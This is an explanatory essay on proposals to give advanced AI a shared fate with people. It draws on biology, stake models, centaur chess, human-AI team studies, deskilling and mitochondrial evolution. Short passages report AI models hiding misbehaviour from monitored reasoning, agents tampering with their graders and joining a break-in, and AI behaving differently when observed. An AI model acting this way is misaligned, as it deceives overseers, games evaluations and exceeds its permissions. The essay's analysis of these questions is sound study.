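# Shared fate between humans and advanced AI: proposals modelled on symbiosis, and whether the bond could last

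## What it means for humans and AI to share a fate

Two parties share a fate when they succeed or fail together, like two climbers on one rope, so that each helps itself by helping the other. Some writers propose arranging for advanced AI systems to do well only if people do, which would give the systems their own reasons not to harm people. Samuel Butler had a similar idea in 1863, when he guessed that machines would treat people kindly because they would depend on people as people depend on the lower animals. In *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, Lo and Zhao (2026) start from Butler's guess and build a mathematical model to find out when it holds. His comparison is less comforting than he made it sound, because people depend on cattle and still eat them.

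### Terms from biology

Symbiosis is a close and lasting association between two unlike organisms, such as humans and their gut bacteria. Biologists use the word whether or not both partners benefit, but in everyday speech, and often in writing about AI, it refers only to beneficial relationships. In mutualism both partners gain: a bee feeds on nectar and carries the flower's pollen. In parasitism one partner gains and harms the other, as a head louse does. In endosymbiosis one partner lives inside the other's cells. The algae that feed reef corals live this way, as did the bacterium whose descendants became the mitochondrion, the part of a human cell that supplies most of its energy.

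Biologists judge whether an organism gains from a partnership by comparing it with the same organism without its partner. In *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry*, Mohseni (2026) applies this standard to AI, defining the relationship as mutualistic only if people end up better off than they were before AI and the AI is better off than it would be without people. He distinguishes this baseline from what each side would get if bargaining between them broke down, which can be much worse. For example, a shopkeeper who pays protection money is better off than if he refused and had his window broken, but worse off than before the gang came to town.

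Dependence is what a party would lose if its partner disappeared. It can be one-sided, as when a houseplant would die without its owner but the owner would lose little without the plant. It can be mutual, as between two people who run a bakery, one baking and the other serving customers. It can also be total on both sides, as with some figs that rely on a wasp for pollination when the wasp can breed only in the fig.

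But one party can depend on another without treating it well. The head louse, for example, depends entirely on people and does them no good. Some parasites thrive by keeping their host healthy, while others need the host to die so they can spread.

### Alignment, control and shared fate

Suppose a passenger wants to arrive alive. She could pick a driver who cares about her. She could insist on a speed limiter and a second brake pedal on her side. Or she could rely on the fact that the driver would die in the same crash.

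Shared fate puts safety in the AI's circumstances, so that whatever the AI's ends are, they go better when people do well. This differs from alignment and control. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper, Mindermann, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) uses "alignment" to mean creating or modifying AI to meet intended behaviour, goals and values. Its glossary defines "control" as monitoring a system after its creation and intervening where needed. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) uses a definition from the International AI Safety Report to describe the extreme failure of control, in which systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining it is extremely costly or impossible.

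Mohseni's model keeps alignment apart from dependence in a single line. The AI's payoff is

(1 − α) × G + α × u,

where G is how much the AI achieves of its own goal, u is how well people do, and α, between 0 and 1, is the AI's alignment. At α = 0 people carry no weight in the AI's payoff. The AI may still give resources to them, because G itself drops if they can no longer supply labour, institutions and infrastructure. That is shared fate in its pure form. At α = 1 the AI has no goal apart from human welfare and there is nothing left for dependence to do. "Goal" here means only what a system reliably acts as if it pursued, and Mohseni makes no claim about inner states.

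Actual proposals blur the distinction between shared fate and alignment or control. Developers who train an AI on a reward that rises with human welfare are trying to raise α, which is alignment. A law that punishes an AI for acting without human consent is a form of control. The distinction is still useful because a proposal can be presented as shared fate while relying entirely on training or enforcement that its readers already doubt.

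### Why the idea appeals to doubters

Some evidence supports this doubt. Lo and Zhao cite an experiment by Baker and colleagues (2025), who penalised reasoning models for misbehaviour visible in their written reasoning. Under strong pressure, the models kept misbehaving but stopped showing it there. Casper and colleagues also call AI behaviour that undermines control a major challenge to safety testing in practice. They add that developers increasingly use AI to oversee AI, so human operators may struggle to check the overseer. Lo and Zhao also point to a 2026 evaluation at OpenAI with roughly 1,200 AI agents. Much of the agents' activity went into understanding, fooling or tampering with the system that graded them, and about 700 took part in a break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

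Some people may look for a way to make AI safe that requires neither a correct statement of human values nor an overseer who can outwit the system. *Eigenism* (2026), a work on ethics for humans and AI, holds that a shared future requires compatible incentives as well as control, and warns against any arrangement that an AI would tolerate only until it was strong enough to discard people as parasites. *A Co-Evolutionary Theory of Human-AI Coexistence* (2026) proposes "conditional mutualism" in place of obedience and lists what AI systems need from people and their institutions, including data, energy, maintenance and legal permission. It concedes that mutualisms are rarely stable by default. The online essay *Why humans and AI must co-evolve into a single organism* considers the views that alignment is impossible, uncertain or bound to succeed, and proposes co-evolution instead.

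Self-interest also seems likely to survive as an AI becomes more intelligent, or even to grow stronger. Another online essay, *Integrating interdependence into AI alignment*, makes the strongest version of this claim. It argues that an agent with an accurate model of the world will recognise that it depends on many interdependent systems, and will then see that destructive strategies are self-defeating.

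At most, the argument shows that such an agent would protect whatever it actually depends on, which may not include people. A data centre needs electricity, cooling and replacement chips, but it needs people only if they keep those supplies coming. If machines did all of that work, an AI with an accurate model of the world would see that it did not depend on people. Greater intelligence lets an AI estimate its stake in people more precisely, but does not increase that stake.

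### The stake model

Biologists who study cooperation can measure shared fate as fitness interdependence. In *Understanding cooperation through fitness interdependence*, Aktipis, Cronk and colleagues (2018) define this as the degree to which organisms influence each other's success in replicating their genes. Unlike mutualism and symbiosis, which are types of interaction, interdependence is a quantity that can be high, low or negative. The researchers compare it to a Ferris wheel, where riders in the same car rise and fall together, riders in nearby cars mostly do, and riders in opposite cars move in opposite directions. Their human examples include couples with children, soldiers in one unit, and Maasai herders, who enter partnerships in which each must give the other livestock in times of need and expects no repayment.

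The biologist Gilbert Roberts turned the idea into a rule in 2005. Barclay, Bliege Bird and colleagues (2021), in *Cooperating to show that you care*, with Roberts among them, restate it: an organism does well to help whenever

s × b > c.

Here b is the benefit to the partner, c is the cost to the helper, and s is the helper's stake, the fraction of the partner's gain or loss that comes back to the helper. The rule generalises W. D. Hamilton's rule for relatives, which uses genetic relatedness in place of s. Relatedness is therefore one of several sources of a stake.

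If helping gives the recipient b = 10 and takes c = 2 from the helper, a helper with a stake of 0.5 gets back 5 and comes out ahead. With a stake of 0.1 it gets back only 1, so a helper that considers only its own gain won't help. The break-even stake is c/b, here 0.2.

For AI safety, the pressing question is usually whether an AI will refrain from harm, and the same arithmetic applies. Suppose an AI could gain 2 from an action that causes people a loss of 10. At a stake of 0.5, the AI bears 5 of that loss and ends up worse off. At a stake of 0.1, it bears only 1 and comes out ahead. If the gain were 6 instead of 2, the AI would come out ahead even at a stake of 0.5. A stake therefore deters harm only when the AI's share of the loss is greater than its gain.

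AI systems, unlike animals, have no genes, so for them "benefit" has to mean progress toward whatever ends a system acts on. A figure such as 0.5 therefore depends on how one measures human and machine gains on a common scale. Beliefs about a stake can also be wrong. Aktipis and colleagues note that false signs of interdependence, such as the manipulative use of words like "brother", can lead people to sacrifice themselves for others who have no such bond with them.

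### Whose stake, and for how long

One party can have a stake in another without the other having a stake in it. Barclay (2025), in *Partner choice increases observed reciprocity-based cooperation but decreases unobserved stake-based cooperation*, gives the example of a tree that grows leaves for its own benefit and happens to shade the animals beneath it. The animals have a stake in the tree, even though it has none in them.

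Each party's stake in the other affects only its own conduct, so the most important stake is that of the party that can do more harm. If AI becomes the stronger party, human safety under shared fate depends on the AI's stake in people.

Human dependence on AI does not by itself raise that stake. If a country's hospitals, power grid and payments all ran on AI, its people would have an enormous stake in the AI, but s in the AI's own calculation would not change. Dependence can help indirectly, because people who rely on a system have good reason to power and repair it. But any stake the AI then has comes from the power and repairs, and lasts only while nothing else can supply them. Deep dependence may even hurt people, since a country that had forgotten how to run a hospital without AI would have a great deal to lose if bargaining failed. In Mohseni's model, the more people stand to lose from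 such a failure, the smaller the share they end up with, or at best the share stays the same.

Of the two directions of dependence, AI's dependence on humans is the one that matters, but even that guarantees less than Butler supposed. An AI that needs human work has a reason to keep people able to work, but not necessarily to help them live well. Mohseni finds that an AI that doesn't care about people and has enough bargaining power need only give them enough to keep them supplying it, which may be less than they had before AI existed. Lo and Zhao identify a separate problem with competition between AI lineages, which are families of systems descended from a common model. Suppose one lineage gives up 2 to provide people with a benefit of 10, and half of that benefit flows back to AI as a whole. If ten lineages split that 5 evenly, each receives 0.5, so the helper has a net loss of 1.5 while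 each of its nine rivals gains 0.5. Lo and Zhao conclude that natural selection among lineages favours helping only when people direct their support to the lineages that helped.

A stake can also shrink while the partner stays exactly as useful as before. Barclay models an organism that can pay a cost a to make its partner more likely to survive. Let V be everything the partnership would still yield, d the amount by which the help raises the partner's chance of survival, and f the chance of finding an equally good replacement. If nobody is watching, help pays when

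(1 − f) × d × V > a.

When V = 10, d = 0.5 and a = 2, helping a partner that cannot be replaced returns 5, more than the 2 it takes. With an 80 per cent chance of a replacement, helping returns only 1, so the organism does better to let the partner go. In earlier experiments by Barclay and Pleasant, people were less willing to pay to keep a partner in the game when a good alternative was available, which fits the model.

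In the model, easy replacement also usually makes help more worthwhile when others can see it, because a good reputation attracts new partners. A replaceable partner may therefore get a good deal of visible courtesy but very little protection. This means that an AI's conduct under observation may be a poor test of its stake in people.

### Six possible bonds

The proposals differ mainly in where the AI's stake in people is supposed to come from.

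- Skill: people and machines each do what the other does badly, as in the partnership that the psychologist J. C. R. Licklider described in 1960.
- Joint reproduction: a human-AI pairing copies and spreads only as a whole, so that natural selection acts on the pair.
- Reward: developers build people's outcomes into the quantity that they train the AI to maximise.
- Institutional rules: laws or the design of an organisation make human participation a required step, so that the AI cannot get its work done without it.
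- Trade: people and AI systems exchange goods and services under property and contract law, and each side would lose the gains if it turned on the other.
- Material need: AI runs on hardware that people still mine for, manufacture, power and repair.

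## Partnership through complementary skills: Licklider's symbiosis and its record

The first bond on that list rests on a difference in ability, which lets people and machines achieve more together than either could alone. Licklider (1960) named this idea in *Man-Computer Symbiosis*. At the time, using a computer meant handing a problem to a programmer and waiting, and Licklider imagined a commander trying to direct a battle that way. The commander formulates his problem today and spends tomorrow with a programmer. Next week he gets 47 seconds of computing and a sheet of paper 20 feet long. By then the battle is over. Licklider wanted a machine that could take part in the thinking as it happened.

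### Licklider's partnership

Licklider's model was the fig tree and its wasp, which depend totally on each other. The wasp's larva feeds inside the fig. Licklider hoped that human brains and computers would soon form an equally close pair.

Licklider's evidence was a record of what he did during the hours he counted as work in the spring and summer of 1957, though he admitted that a sample of one was inadequate. About 85 per cent of his "thinking" time went on getting into a position to think: finding information, calculating, plotting graphs or teaching an assistant to plot them. At one point he needed to compare six sets of measurements of how well listeners understand speech in noise. No two experimenters had measured the noise in the same way, so he spent several hours converting their figures and then saw the answer in a few seconds. He was also embarrassed to find that he chose what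 to work on largely by whether the clerical labour was manageable.

Licklider therefore divided the work between people and computers. People would set the goals, form the hypotheses, choose the criteria and judge the results. They would also handle situations so improbable that the computer had no routine for them. Computers would do the "routinizable" work of turning hypotheses into models, testing them against data, running simulations and plotting the results. They would also suggest decisions where they could, but in a clearly secondary role.

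The fig and the wasp are a poor analogy for this partnership. A wasp starves without figs, but a 1960 computer without a user sat idle and had no goals of its own to be frustrated. Licklider proposed the partnership to improve thinking, not to protect people from machines. Anyone who uses it as a safety proposal has to add a reason for the machine to need the person, which his paper does not give.

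### An interim arrangement

Licklider did not expect the partnership to last, though later admirers often leave this out. To avoid arguing with believers in artificial intelligence, he conceded that machines would one day dominate thinking without human help. An Air Force study group had estimated that machines would not do much militarily significant thinking by themselves before 1980. Licklider reckoned this left about five years to develop the symbiosis and 15 to use it, though he added that the 15 "may be 10 or 500". He expected those years to be the most creative in human history. He qualified even the role of people in setting goals, reserving it for them "at least in the early years".

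Licklider also did not count every human-machine system as a symbiosis. In some large computer centres of his day, the operators mainly did whatever engineers had found infeasible to automate. He called such systems "semi-automatic", meaning that they had been intended to be fully automatic but had fallen short. A modern equivalent would be a warehouse where robots do everything except handle soft or oddly shaped goods, which they can't grip reliably. The people who handle those goods are useful, but they would lose their jobs once someone built a better gripper.

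This second passage is awkward for some current proposals. In *AI as Part of Self*, Gutoreva, Tsim and Papakonstantinou (2026) argue that safety has to come from the design of the human-AI pair as a whole, with people and machines in complementary roles that constrain each other. People would keep goal-setting, judgement and responsibility. But they also aim to move human effort toward functions that "remain difficult to automate", together with some that they consider irreducibly human. If the functions left to people are only difficult to automate, the person is in the position of the warehouse worker. The proposal then depends on there being valuable work that no machine will learn to do, and the position paper argues for this without presenting its own data.

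### Measuring what the AI would lose

A bond of skill holds an AI only as far as the AI does better with people than without them. For any one task, that is

P(pair) − P(AI alone),

where P is performance on whatever scale suits the task. This difference is the AI's dependence on people for the task. Once it falls to zero, skill gives the AI no reason to keep its partner.

Researchers more often report other comparisons. Ciancarini and Pareschi (2026) distinguish two of them in *What Counts as Strategic Reasoning?*, a review of chess research. "Augmentation" is the pair's result minus the result of the human working alone, and "synergy" is the pair's result minus that of whichever partner does better alone. Augmentation shows how much people depend on the AI, but not how much the AI depends on them. Licklider predicted only augmentation, writing that the partnership would do intellectual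 work much more effectively "than man alone".

People working with an AI can do better than people alone and still do worse than the AI alone. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) describes an experiment in which participants classified items with advice from an AI that was right 73 per cent of the time. On photographs of birds, people alone scored 81 per cent and people with the AI scored 90 per cent, 17 points higher than the AI alone. On hotel reviews, some of them fake, people alone scored 55 per cent. People with the AI scored 69 per cent, which was 14 points higher than people alone but 4 points lower than the AI alone.

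Zero is also a generous threshold. People need pay and sleep, and they answer slowly, so a human partner who adds only one point may not be worth having. There may also be a substitute, such as a second AI system that catches the same errors. The difference a human partner makes matters only to an AI that acts as if it wanted the task done well.

### Chess from 2005 to 2026

Chess has the longest record of this difference because people, programs and pairs can all play the same game. Garry Kasparov, the world champion who lost a match to IBM's computer Deep Blue in 1997, introduced chess for human-computer pairs a year later. Such a pair is called a "centaur", after the half-human creature of Greek myth. In eight online "freestyle" tournaments from 2005 to 2008, anyone could enter with any mixture of people and machines.

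Two American amateurs, Steven Cramton and Zackary Stephen, won the first freestyle chess tournament in June 2005, and people still tell the story. Their ratings were 1685 and 1398, while a grandmaster's is typically 2500 or more. According to ChessBase's *Dark horse ZackS wins Freestyle Chess Tournament* (2005), they used three computers and beat teams of strong grandmasters. Two versions of Hydra, a purpose-built chess machine with 16 or 32 processors, were eliminated before the quarter-finals, as ChessBase reported in *Hydra misses the quarter-finals of Freestyle tournament* (2005). The amateurs' skill lay in running the computers, and Kasparov later concluded that a good way of working with several engines could make up for weaker chess.

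Shoresh and Loewenstein (2024) write in *Modeling the Centaur* that centaurs consistently won these tournaments, although chess programs were already stronger than any human. The second event is a less clear example, because its winner played with Hydra and it is uncertain how much a person added.

By 2007, human-computer teams seemed to have only a small advantage over computers playing chess alone. In the sixth Freestyle tournament, which had 112 participants, a 32-processor machine playing without human help came first in the stage before the finals (Nickel 2007, *Mission Control takes over in Freestyle Tournament*), but only sixth in the finals. Vasik Rajlich won the tournament, playing with his wife Iweta, an international master (Nickel 2007, *Rajlich wins Sixth PAL/CSS Freestyle Tournament*).

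Tournament results depend partly on luck and hardware, so the quality of the moves is a useful second check. *Freestyle Chess Versus Computers Alone* used Stockfish 4, a strong program released in 2013, to grade 850 freestyle performances and 849 by computers alone from the same years. Freestyle entries took 85 of the top 100 places when performances were ranked by how often they matched Stockfish's preferred move, but slightly fewer than half when ranked by the average size of their errors. People were probably improving on the computers' play in those years, but the second ranking leaves doubt about how much.

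Later evidence counts against the centaur. At a freestyle event on the Infinity Chess server in 2017, an engine called Zor finished first and the best centaur third. One tournament is weak evidence, though, and Kasparov said the same year that a centaur with a suitable operator could still beat the best machines.

Human help lasted longer in correspondence chess, where players have days for each move and may use engines freely. Edwards (2023), who had won the 32nd world championship, shows in *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess* how he used to beat opponents who had the same software. Against one of them he found a rook move whose value engines of the time could not calculate. In a 2017 game he won with a human idea that he checked by computer. Such chances nearly vanished after engines built on neural networks arrived. Hans Berliner had won the fifth championship with 12 more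 wins than losses, while Edwards won his with only two more, and one of his wins came from a clerical error.

The championship has become even harder to win. In August, Tani (2026) told the correspondence federation in *Report of the Title Tournament Commissioner* that 54 per cent of the games in the 34th final had finished, all of them draws. This evidence is indirect, because the remaining games may include wins and no engine is playing unaided in the final for comparison. Chess may also be a draw when both sides play well enough, in which case extra human skill could not produce a win. Even so, people competing for a world title with equal access to engines are finding almost no way to affect the result through their own skill.

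The human contribution therefore ended at different times in fast and slow chess. In fast play, it was still visible in 2007 but seems to have disappeared by about 2017. In correspondence chess, which is slower, it lasted until the early 2020s.

Some researchers object that the human role moved instead of ending. Ciancarini and Pareschi cite a 2023 comparison of human, centaur and engine tournaments by Krakowski and colleagues. Once strong engines were available, ordinary chess ability predicted results less well, while skill at choosing, configuring and tuning engines began to matter. They call the shifting line between tasks where people add something and those where they do not a "dynamic complementarity boundary". This fits Cramton and Stephen, who won by managing their computers, but that work has since been automated too. The economist Tyler Cowen pointed out in Marginal Revolution's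 *“Centaur chess” is now run by computers* (2024) that choosing which engine to trust in a given position had become useful again, because the leading engines work on different principles, and that a program now does the choosing.

A chess simulation by Shoresh and Loewenstein suggests why the weaker player's help disappears even when that player could still contribute. They paired Maia, a program trained to imitate human play at about the level of a strong amateur, with Leela, an engine that learned only by playing itself. When the two disagreed on a move, a "manager" program chose which one's move to play. The researchers scored each team by its share of the points over 1,000 games.

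When Maia and Leela were nearly equal in strength, Maia scored 0.40 alone and Leela 0.35. The team scored 0.54 with a manager trained only to learn which partner to trust in which position, and at most 0.50 with a stronger chess engine as manager. An "oracle" that played out both suggestions against a perfect copy of the opponent before choosing scored 0.80.

They then made Leela stronger in three steps while leaving Maia unchanged. After the first step, both realistic managers still did slightly better than Leela alone. After the next two, they did no better, though the oracle still did considerably better. Maia still had a few valuable moves to contribute, but only the oracle, which could see the future, could identify them. Maia imitates a person, so the result may not apply exactly to people, but it weakens the common reassurance that people will always have something to add. They may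 well have something to add, but that will not help the bond if neither they nor the AI can tell when the AI should listen to them.

### Teams outside chess

The broadest evidence comes from the meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues, published in *Nature Human Behaviour* in October 2024. They searched 5,126 papers and found 74 that reported results for people alone, AI alone and the two together. The 74 papers, published between January 2020 and June 2023, covered 106 experiments and gave 370 effect sizes. The researchers expressed each effect as Hedges' g, roughly the difference between two averages measured in standard deviations, to compare tasks with different scoring.

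Human-AI pairs did better than people alone, with a medium to large effect size of 0.64. But they did worse than the better of the two partners working alone, with an effect size of -0.23 (95 per cent confidence interval -0.39 to -0.07), so giving the task to the stronger partner would have produced better results on average.

The average combines gains and losses. The pair outperformed people alone by 0.46 where the people were better than the AI, but adding people lowered performance by 0.54 where the AI was better. The researchers suspect this is because a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's advice in more than 95 per cent of the systems. Someone who knows more than the AI can tell when it is wrong, but someone who knows less is poorly placed to do so, and will overrule good advice and accept bad advice.

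This is the meta-analysis's most troubling result for shared fate, because pairing people with AI helped only where the AI was the weaker partner. If AI overtakes people at more tasks, more pairings will go from a gain to a loss in performance. But the experiments compare different tasks in one period, so they don't show a particular team losing its advantage as its AI improves.

The kind of task also mattered. Pairs lost 0.27 when choosing among fixed options but gained 0.19 when producing open-ended work such as text or images, though with only 34 measurements that gain could be chance. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that open-ended work mixes inspiration with routine filling-in, so both partners can contribute. Showing people the AI's confidence or an explanation of its advice made no significant difference. Only three experiments assigned parts of the task to each partner in advance,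 as Licklider had proposed, and their average gain of 0.22 was too uncertain to show whether this helps.

These averages have two limitations. The researchers could include only tasks that people and AI can each attempt alone, so the averages leave out work that neither can do without the other, where a bond of skill would be strongest. Most of the AI systems were also much weaker than those of 2026, which probably makes the human contribution look larger than it would be now.

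Medical studies from 2025 had mixed results. In a randomised trial with 92 doctors, Goh and colleagues tested GPT-4, a language model that OpenAI released in 2023, on decisions about managing patients' care. Doctors using the model scored 6.5 percentage points higher than doctors using conventional resources. But there was no detectable difference between doctors using the model and the model alone, so adding a doctor did not measurably improve the model's performance.

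The same year, Zöller and colleagues used a formula to combine independent diagnoses from doctors and language models on more than 2,000 written cases. The mixed groups outperformed groups made up only of doctors or only of models. Doctors and models tended to make different mistakes, so one often had the right answer when the other missed it. Because the formula combined the answers, no one had to judge when to trust the models, which the managers in the chess simulation had failed to do well. The gain still depends on doctors being right often enough in the cases that models get wrong, and better models will get fewer cases wrong.

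There is little direct evidence on whether people and newer systems complement each other, even in chess, where it is easiest to collect. Ciancarini and Pareschi's review covers 84 groups of studies from 2023 to 2026, and only seven of them examined this question.

### When people lose the skill

The pair's advantage over the AI alone can also shrink because the person gets worse, even if the AI stays the same. This is usually called deskilling, and pilots, navigators and accountants have all worried about it with earlier machines.

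The best-known recent evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor looks for growths in the bowel with a camera. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced AI at the end of 2021 to highlight suspicious spots on the screen. Doctors then used the AI in some examinations but not others. The researchers compared only examinations done without it, from the three months before its introduction and the three months after. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4 per cent of 795 patients before and 22.4 per cent of 648 patients after. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

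A drop of six percentage points in three months may be too large for lost skill alone to explain. The study was observational, so the patients or the doctors' workload may also have changed between the two periods. It also measured the doctors working without the AI, so it cannot show what they add when the AI is on. If the drop does reflect lost skill, though, the doctors need the AI more than before because they do worse without it, and they contribute less to the partnership because they notice less of what the AI misses.

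*Can We Tell if ChatGPT is a Parasite?* (Hu-Bolz and Stovold, 2025) uses game theory to describe a person who can answer a question either by investigating the world, which takes effort, or by asking a chatbot, which is easier but less reliable. The chatbot learns about the person's surroundings only from what the person types. As the person asks more, the chatbot's answers fit better and investigating unaided gets harder, so the person keeps asking. By the end, the chatbot has the information and the person can no longer work well without the chatbot's help.

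Hu-Bolz and Stovold simulated a game with three players: a user, a machine and the user's environment. In the simplest version each player has two states, such as a user who knows the task well or poorly. The user learns by trial and error which prompts work best. The researchers measured how much one player's past behaviour helped to predict another's next state. In one setting, where the machine had little influence on the user, information flowed strongly from user to machine and hardly at all the other way. The machine followed the user closely at first and stopped once it had found a good strategy, which the researchers call parasitic behaviour.

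That label goes beyond what the simulation shows. A parasite harms its host, but a one-way flow of information need not harm anyone. A doctor, for example, learns a great deal from a patient who learns little medicine in return. None of the equations makes the user's skill fade with disuse, so deskilling is part of the model's motivation, not one of its results. The researchers acknowledge that they have not yet calibrated the model with real data. The more useful finding for shared fate is that the machine stopped following the user once it had learned enough. If an AI needs people mainly as a source of information, it may stop needing them once it has that information.

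Deskilling is at least partly a matter of choice. Gutoreva and colleagues note that people have handed mental work to writing and arithmetic for centuries, and often reorganised their thinking instead of losing it. They blame "unstructured delegation", in which people let an AI evaluate evidence for them without taking on a new role themselves, and they would require systems to justify their answers, signal uncertainty and draw on varied sources. A hospital could similarly make its doctors do some examinations without AI. Such measures can preserve people's skills, but they cannot keep people ahead of an AI that improves. The best correspondence chess players, for example, lost most of their chances to win even though they had not got worse at chess.

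### Brain-computer interfaces

If people cannot stay useful as separate partners, they might stay useful by merging with machines. Elon Musk, who co-founded the implant company Neuralink, argues that people take in information quickly but send it out slowly, through fingers and speech, and that a fast link to the brain would let them keep up with AI. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, wrote in a 2017 essay, *The Merge*, that some kind of merger was probably the best outcome for people. In *My Techno-Optimism* (2023), Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, similarly hoped that closer links would keep people involved in the thinking, leaving less to gain by cutting them out.

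So far, the technology has served a different purpose: restoring abilities that other people already have. Neuralink put its first implant into a person in January 2024, and its early users were people with paralysis, who benefited greatly from being able to move a computer cursor by thought. Merge Labs, which Altman co-founded, announced funding from OpenAI and other investors in January 2026. It started as a research laboratory without a product, and it aims to reach neurons with molecules and ultrasound instead of implanted electrodes. Neither company has shown that an implant lets a person add anything to an AI's work that they could not add with a keyboard.

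The main objection to a wider channel out of the brain is that the brain would still be the slow part. Zheng and Meister, in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (2025), estimate that people think and act at about 10 bits per second when typing, playing video games or solving puzzles. The senses take in information roughly a hundred million times faster. If that estimate is right, a wider channel would go mostly unused. Licklider had already called people "noisy, narrow-band devices" in 1960. To deal with the difference in speed, he proposed that each computer divide its time among many users so that it would never have to wait for one of them.

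An implant could still help a person convey things that the AI doesn't know and that she finds hard to put into words, such as what she wants or how a pain feels. But a faster connection wouldn't help a chess player whose suggestions no longer improve on the engine's, because it would only deliver the same suggestions sooner.

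## How a free-living bacterium became the mitochondrion, and how some cells lost it

Partners who rely on each other's skills can part once one learns the other's job. One partnership between unlike organisms has proved much harder to leave and has lasted about two billion years. It exists in eukaryotic cells, which keep their DNA in a nucleus and nearly always contain mitochondria. These cells make up all animals, plants and fungi, as well as many single-celled organisms. *Physiology, anaerobes, and the origin of mitosing cells 50 years on* (Martin, 2017) states the theory that some structures in eukaryotic cells descend from free-living microbes that came to live inside a host, including the mitochondrion, whose ancestor was a bacterium.

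Mitochondria are best known for using oxygen to make ATP, the molecule that fuels cells. They also assemble iron-sulphur clusters, small groups of atoms that many proteins need to function. A cell can make ATP in other ways, as yeast does when it ferments sugar, but no known cell lives without iron-sulphur clusters.

### From two organisms to one cell

Biologists reconstruct the merger from the genes of living organisms because no fossil records it. The merger changed whether each partner could live alone and which one controlled the other's reproduction. Athreya (2025) similarly describes endosymbiosis by how much the partners depend on each other to survive and how closely they are synchronised.

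The host was probably an archaeon or a near relative. Archaea are microbes that resemble bacteria but form a separate branch of life. The bacterium belonged to a large group called the Alphaproteobacteria, or was closely related to it. At first, either partner could have left, and each divided at its own pace.

At some stage the bacterium and its host began to exchange products. According to the hydrogen hypothesis, the bacterium gave off hydrogen as waste and the host lived on it. Chen, Stefely and colleagues (2026), in *Comparative analysis of mitochondrial proteomes across the tree of life*, reconstructed the mitochondria of the last common ancestor of all living eukaryotes. These could probably make energy with or without oxygen, and they contained an enzyme that produces hydrogen. This fits an early exchange of hydrogen, but the enzyme may have come from another microbe. While the partners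 only exchanged products, both kept all their genes. Either could still have left, though perhaps it would have grown more slowly, and neither controlled the other's reproduction.

Then the host's daughter cells began to inherit the bacteria. A bacterium now left descendants mainly when its host divided, so killing the host would usually end its own line. It still had most of its genes and might have escaped to live alone or in another host. Host and bacteria each had some control over reproduction. The bacteria could spread no faster than their hosts, but inside each cell they could still compete to multiply fastest.

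The bacterium lost so many genes that it could no longer survive outside its host, though each loss may have done little harm at the time. *The curious case of vanishing mitochondria* (Karnkowska and Hampl, 2016) puts the number of genes that disappeared or moved to the nucleus at 1,000 to 3,000. A bacterium that can absorb an amino acid from its host can lose the genes for making that amino acid without harm. Other genes moved when pieces of bacterial DNA ended up in the nucleus. Once the nuclear copy worked, the bacterium no longer needed its own copy, which could then decay.

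The host lost abilities too. Chen and colleagues think that the new mitochondrial pathways displaced older systems in the host, possibly including its own way of making energy with oxygen. As those systems disappeared, the host could no longer do without its bacteria.

A gene in the nucleus can serve the mitochondrion only if the protein it encodes can get inside. The host makes these proteins in the cytosol, the fluid outside the cell's internal compartments. Many carry a short stretch that marks them for delivery to the mitochondrion. Protein complexes in the mitochondrion's two membranes recognise this marker and pass the protein through. *Endosymbiosis* (2022), a textbook chapter, gives protein import as one working test for telling an organelle from a bacterium that lives inside a cell. Import also gave the host control over the mitochondrion's reproduction, because a mitochondrion cannot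 grow or divide without proteins encoded in the nucleus. The carriers that let ATP out also came mostly from the host. Chen and colleagues trace the main family of these carriers to early eukaryotes, not to the bacterium.

Human mitochondria still have 37 genes. Thirteen encode proteins, and the other 24 make RNA molecules that help build those proteins. The nucleus encodes about 99 per cent of the proteins in human mitochondria. Some other eukaryotes have kept as many as 66 protein-coding genes in the mitochondrion, while at least five lineages have kept the organelle but lost all its DNA. By this stage neither partner can leave. The host's control kept growing long after the merger, since much of the machinery that divides and destroys mitochondria in human cells appeared only within the animal lineage.

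### Disputes over order and timing

The steps may have overlapped or come in a different order. Zachar's 2020 review *Endosymbiosis before eukaryotes* describes the order in which early eukaryotes acquired the nucleus, mitochondria and the ability to engulf prey as unknown. Biologists also disagree about whether complex cells needed mitochondria to evolve or acquired them afterwards. If mitochondria came late, the host was already a fairly complex cell that lived without them and only later came to need them. If they came early, complex cells may have depended on them from the start.

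Chen and colleagues find evidence that the mitochondrion arrived late. They estimated how much each gene had changed from when it entered the lineage to the time of the last common ancestor of living eukaryotes, since a gene that arrived early had longer to change. Genes from the archaeal host appeared to have arrived early, and genes from the Alphaproteobacteria late. Mitochondrial proteins also arrived later on average than those of the nucleus, the cell's internal skeleton and most of its internal membranes.

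The bacterium's genes might have evolved at a different rate, which would make their arrival look later than it was. But mitochondrial proteins from other sources gave the same late date, and the method correctly placed the chloroplast, the part of a plant cell that captures sunlight, after the mitochondrion. These results make a late arrival more likely, but they don't settle the matter, because the traces are faint after some two billion years.

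### Whether the bond is mutual

The usual test for mutualism is to compare an organism in the partnership with the same organism living alone, but this is impossible for the mitochondrion because no free-living version of it survives. In *Endosymbiosis: The feeling is not mutual*, Keeling and McCutcheon (2017) question the assumption that organelles and their hosts are mutualists, and raise the same doubt about bacteria that supply insects and other hosts with nutrients. The host's gain from these arrangements is usually clear, but the bacterium's is much harder to establish.

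In some present-day partnerships, we can compare how the smaller partner does inside its host and outside it, and it is not always better off inside. *Chlorella*, a green alga, lives inside the single-celled *Paramecium bursaria*, feeds it with the products of photosynthesis and receives nitrogen compounds in return. *Can a Symbiont (Also) Be Food?* cites it as a symbiont that does worse inside its host than it would living free. Sørensen, Lowe and colleagues (2019), in *The role of exploitation in the establishment of mutualistic microbial symbioses*, argue that many such partnerships begin with the host exploiting its partner. Mutual benefit from the start requires rather special conditions, but it can evolve later from exploitation.

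A symbiont can also exploit its host, and the mitochondrion's ancestor may have been a parasite that got trapped inside a host cell. *Metabolic Contributions of an Alphaproteobacterial Endosymbiont in the Apicomplexan Cardiosporidium cionae* notes that the mitochondrion's closest living relatives are probably the Rickettsiales, an order of bacteria that live inside other cells and are closely related to pathogens.

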